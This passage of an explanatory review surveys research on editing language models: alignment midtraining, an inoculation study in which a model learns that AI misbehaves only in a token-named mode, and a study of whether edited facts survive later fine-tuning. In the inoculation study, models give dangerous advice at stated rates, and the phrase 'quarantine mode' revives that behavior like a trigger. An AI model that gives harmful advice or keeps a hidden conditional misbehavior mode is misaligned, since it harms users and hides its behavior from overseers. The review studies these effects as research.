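In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak and colleagues trained a model similar to o4-mini on some of the same documents. The documents affected its answers to multiple-choice questions like those Tice and colleagues had used. But after the model had learned to reason at length, documents about good AI systems had no consistent advantage over documents about bad ones in realistic conversations and tasks. The two studies are compatible if the documents mainly affect behavior close to what they describe. Korbak and colleagues also used only 340 million tokens of documents, compared with about 5.5 billion in the main experiment by Tice and colleagues.

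Khursheed and colleagues, whose work Jose and Stastny summarize, combined SDF with training on conversations that followed a set of written principles. Adding SDF did not improve the model's behavior, and the model misbehaved in more of the contexts that resembled its earlier training.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token, free of old associations, to the vocabulary of a model with 120 billion weights. They trained the model on documents in which AI systems behave badly only in a mode named by that token. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave bad advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model trained with a similar prompt but without the documents. On broader tests of misbehavior, the rates were 17% and 41%.

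This is the opposite of what Jose and Stastny found, perhaps partly because the new word had no old associations. But the model still linked the new word to existing ones. Telling it in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode" brought the rate of bad advice back up to 51%. The method also worked inconsistently in a smaller and a larger model, and increasing the documents from 300 million tokens to 1.8 billion made it less effective. Even documents in which the special mode made an AI system talk about baking reduced misbehavior somewhat, so not all of the benefit came from the new word's meaning.

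Together, these studies suggest that a model's stated beliefs don't reliably predict what it will learn next. They all concern values, habits or rules of conduct, so they don't measure what would happen if a category such as "planet" were redefined.

### How many edits survive more training

Developers often fine-tune a model again for a purpose unrelated to an earlier edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts into several models and then trained the models on common-sense reasoning questions. These are some of their success rates for 100 edits to question-answering facts:

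| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Fine-tuning all the weights barely affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of those in Llama 2. Whether an edit lasts therefore depends on the model and the kind of training, and a tester should name both.

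Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 facts they had edited into GPT-2 XL with 100 unedited facts the model already knew. Before fine-tuning, they removed any training text that contained keywords from either group. The model kept about 80% of the unedited facts however they trained it, but usually lost more of the edited ones. With ROME, the model initially gave the edited answers a probability above 99%, compared with around 60% for the unedited facts, so high confidence just after an edit doesn't show that the edit will last.

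The gap depended on the editing method. MALMEN, which, like MEND, uses a second network, nearly closed it for three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang suggest that ordinary facts last longer because a model learns them from many different sentences and stores them across many layers. If so, SDF should produce more durable edits than ROME, though neither study tested it.

When an edit fades during fine-tuning, the old answer often doesn't come back. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that Apple, not Microsoft, had developed Windows Mobile 6.5. With fine-tuning, "Apple" became less likely and "Intel" replaced it. Cheng and colleagues edited a model to say that the engraver Laurent Cars had worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, and after fine-tuning it answered "London". In other cases, the original answer returned. Wen and Zhang infer that ROME is good at erasing the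 old fact, but the mask that Holmov and colleagues trained recovered many old answers after ROME edits.

A definition could fade in the same way. After enough unrelated training, the model in the planet example might call Pluto a moon or an asteroid, which fits neither the old rule nor the new one. A test that checks only whether the model still denies that Pluto is a planet would count either answer as a success. A tester should record what the model calls Pluto and whether it still gives the right reason.

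### Whether a concept has to last

People also lose concepts. Stich's Mrs. T knew what an assassination was before she became ill and lost her memory. Someone who learned to find the derivative of a function at school, and can't do it twenty years later, once had the concept of a derivative. So a concept doesn't have to last for someone to have had it, and an edit that disappears after a week of fine-tuning could have changed the model's concept for that week.

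How an edit disappears can be evidence of what kind of change it made. If training on movie reviews removes the IAU's new definition of "planet" but leaves the model's definition of "mammal" intact, the edit probably depended on a narrower change than ordinary learning produces. If both disappear, the training has damaged the model and shows little about the edit. If the model drops the IAU's definition after training on a later resolution that replaces it, the model has learned the replacement rather than forgotten the edit.

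A developer who plans to train a model further has a practical reason to want edits that last through that training, whatever concepts turn out to be. It makes sense to measure durability for that purpose and report it separately from evidence that the edit changed the concept.

The catalogue of codes tests whether the model extends a lesson to the right new cases, which is part of having a concept. This is different from testing durability, but the two are easy to confuse because both involve more training. If the model gives Pluto the code K, it may never have adopted the new concept, or learning the codes may have erased it. To tell which happened, the tester can keep the training short and check right afterward whether the model still sorts other bodies by the IAU's conditions.
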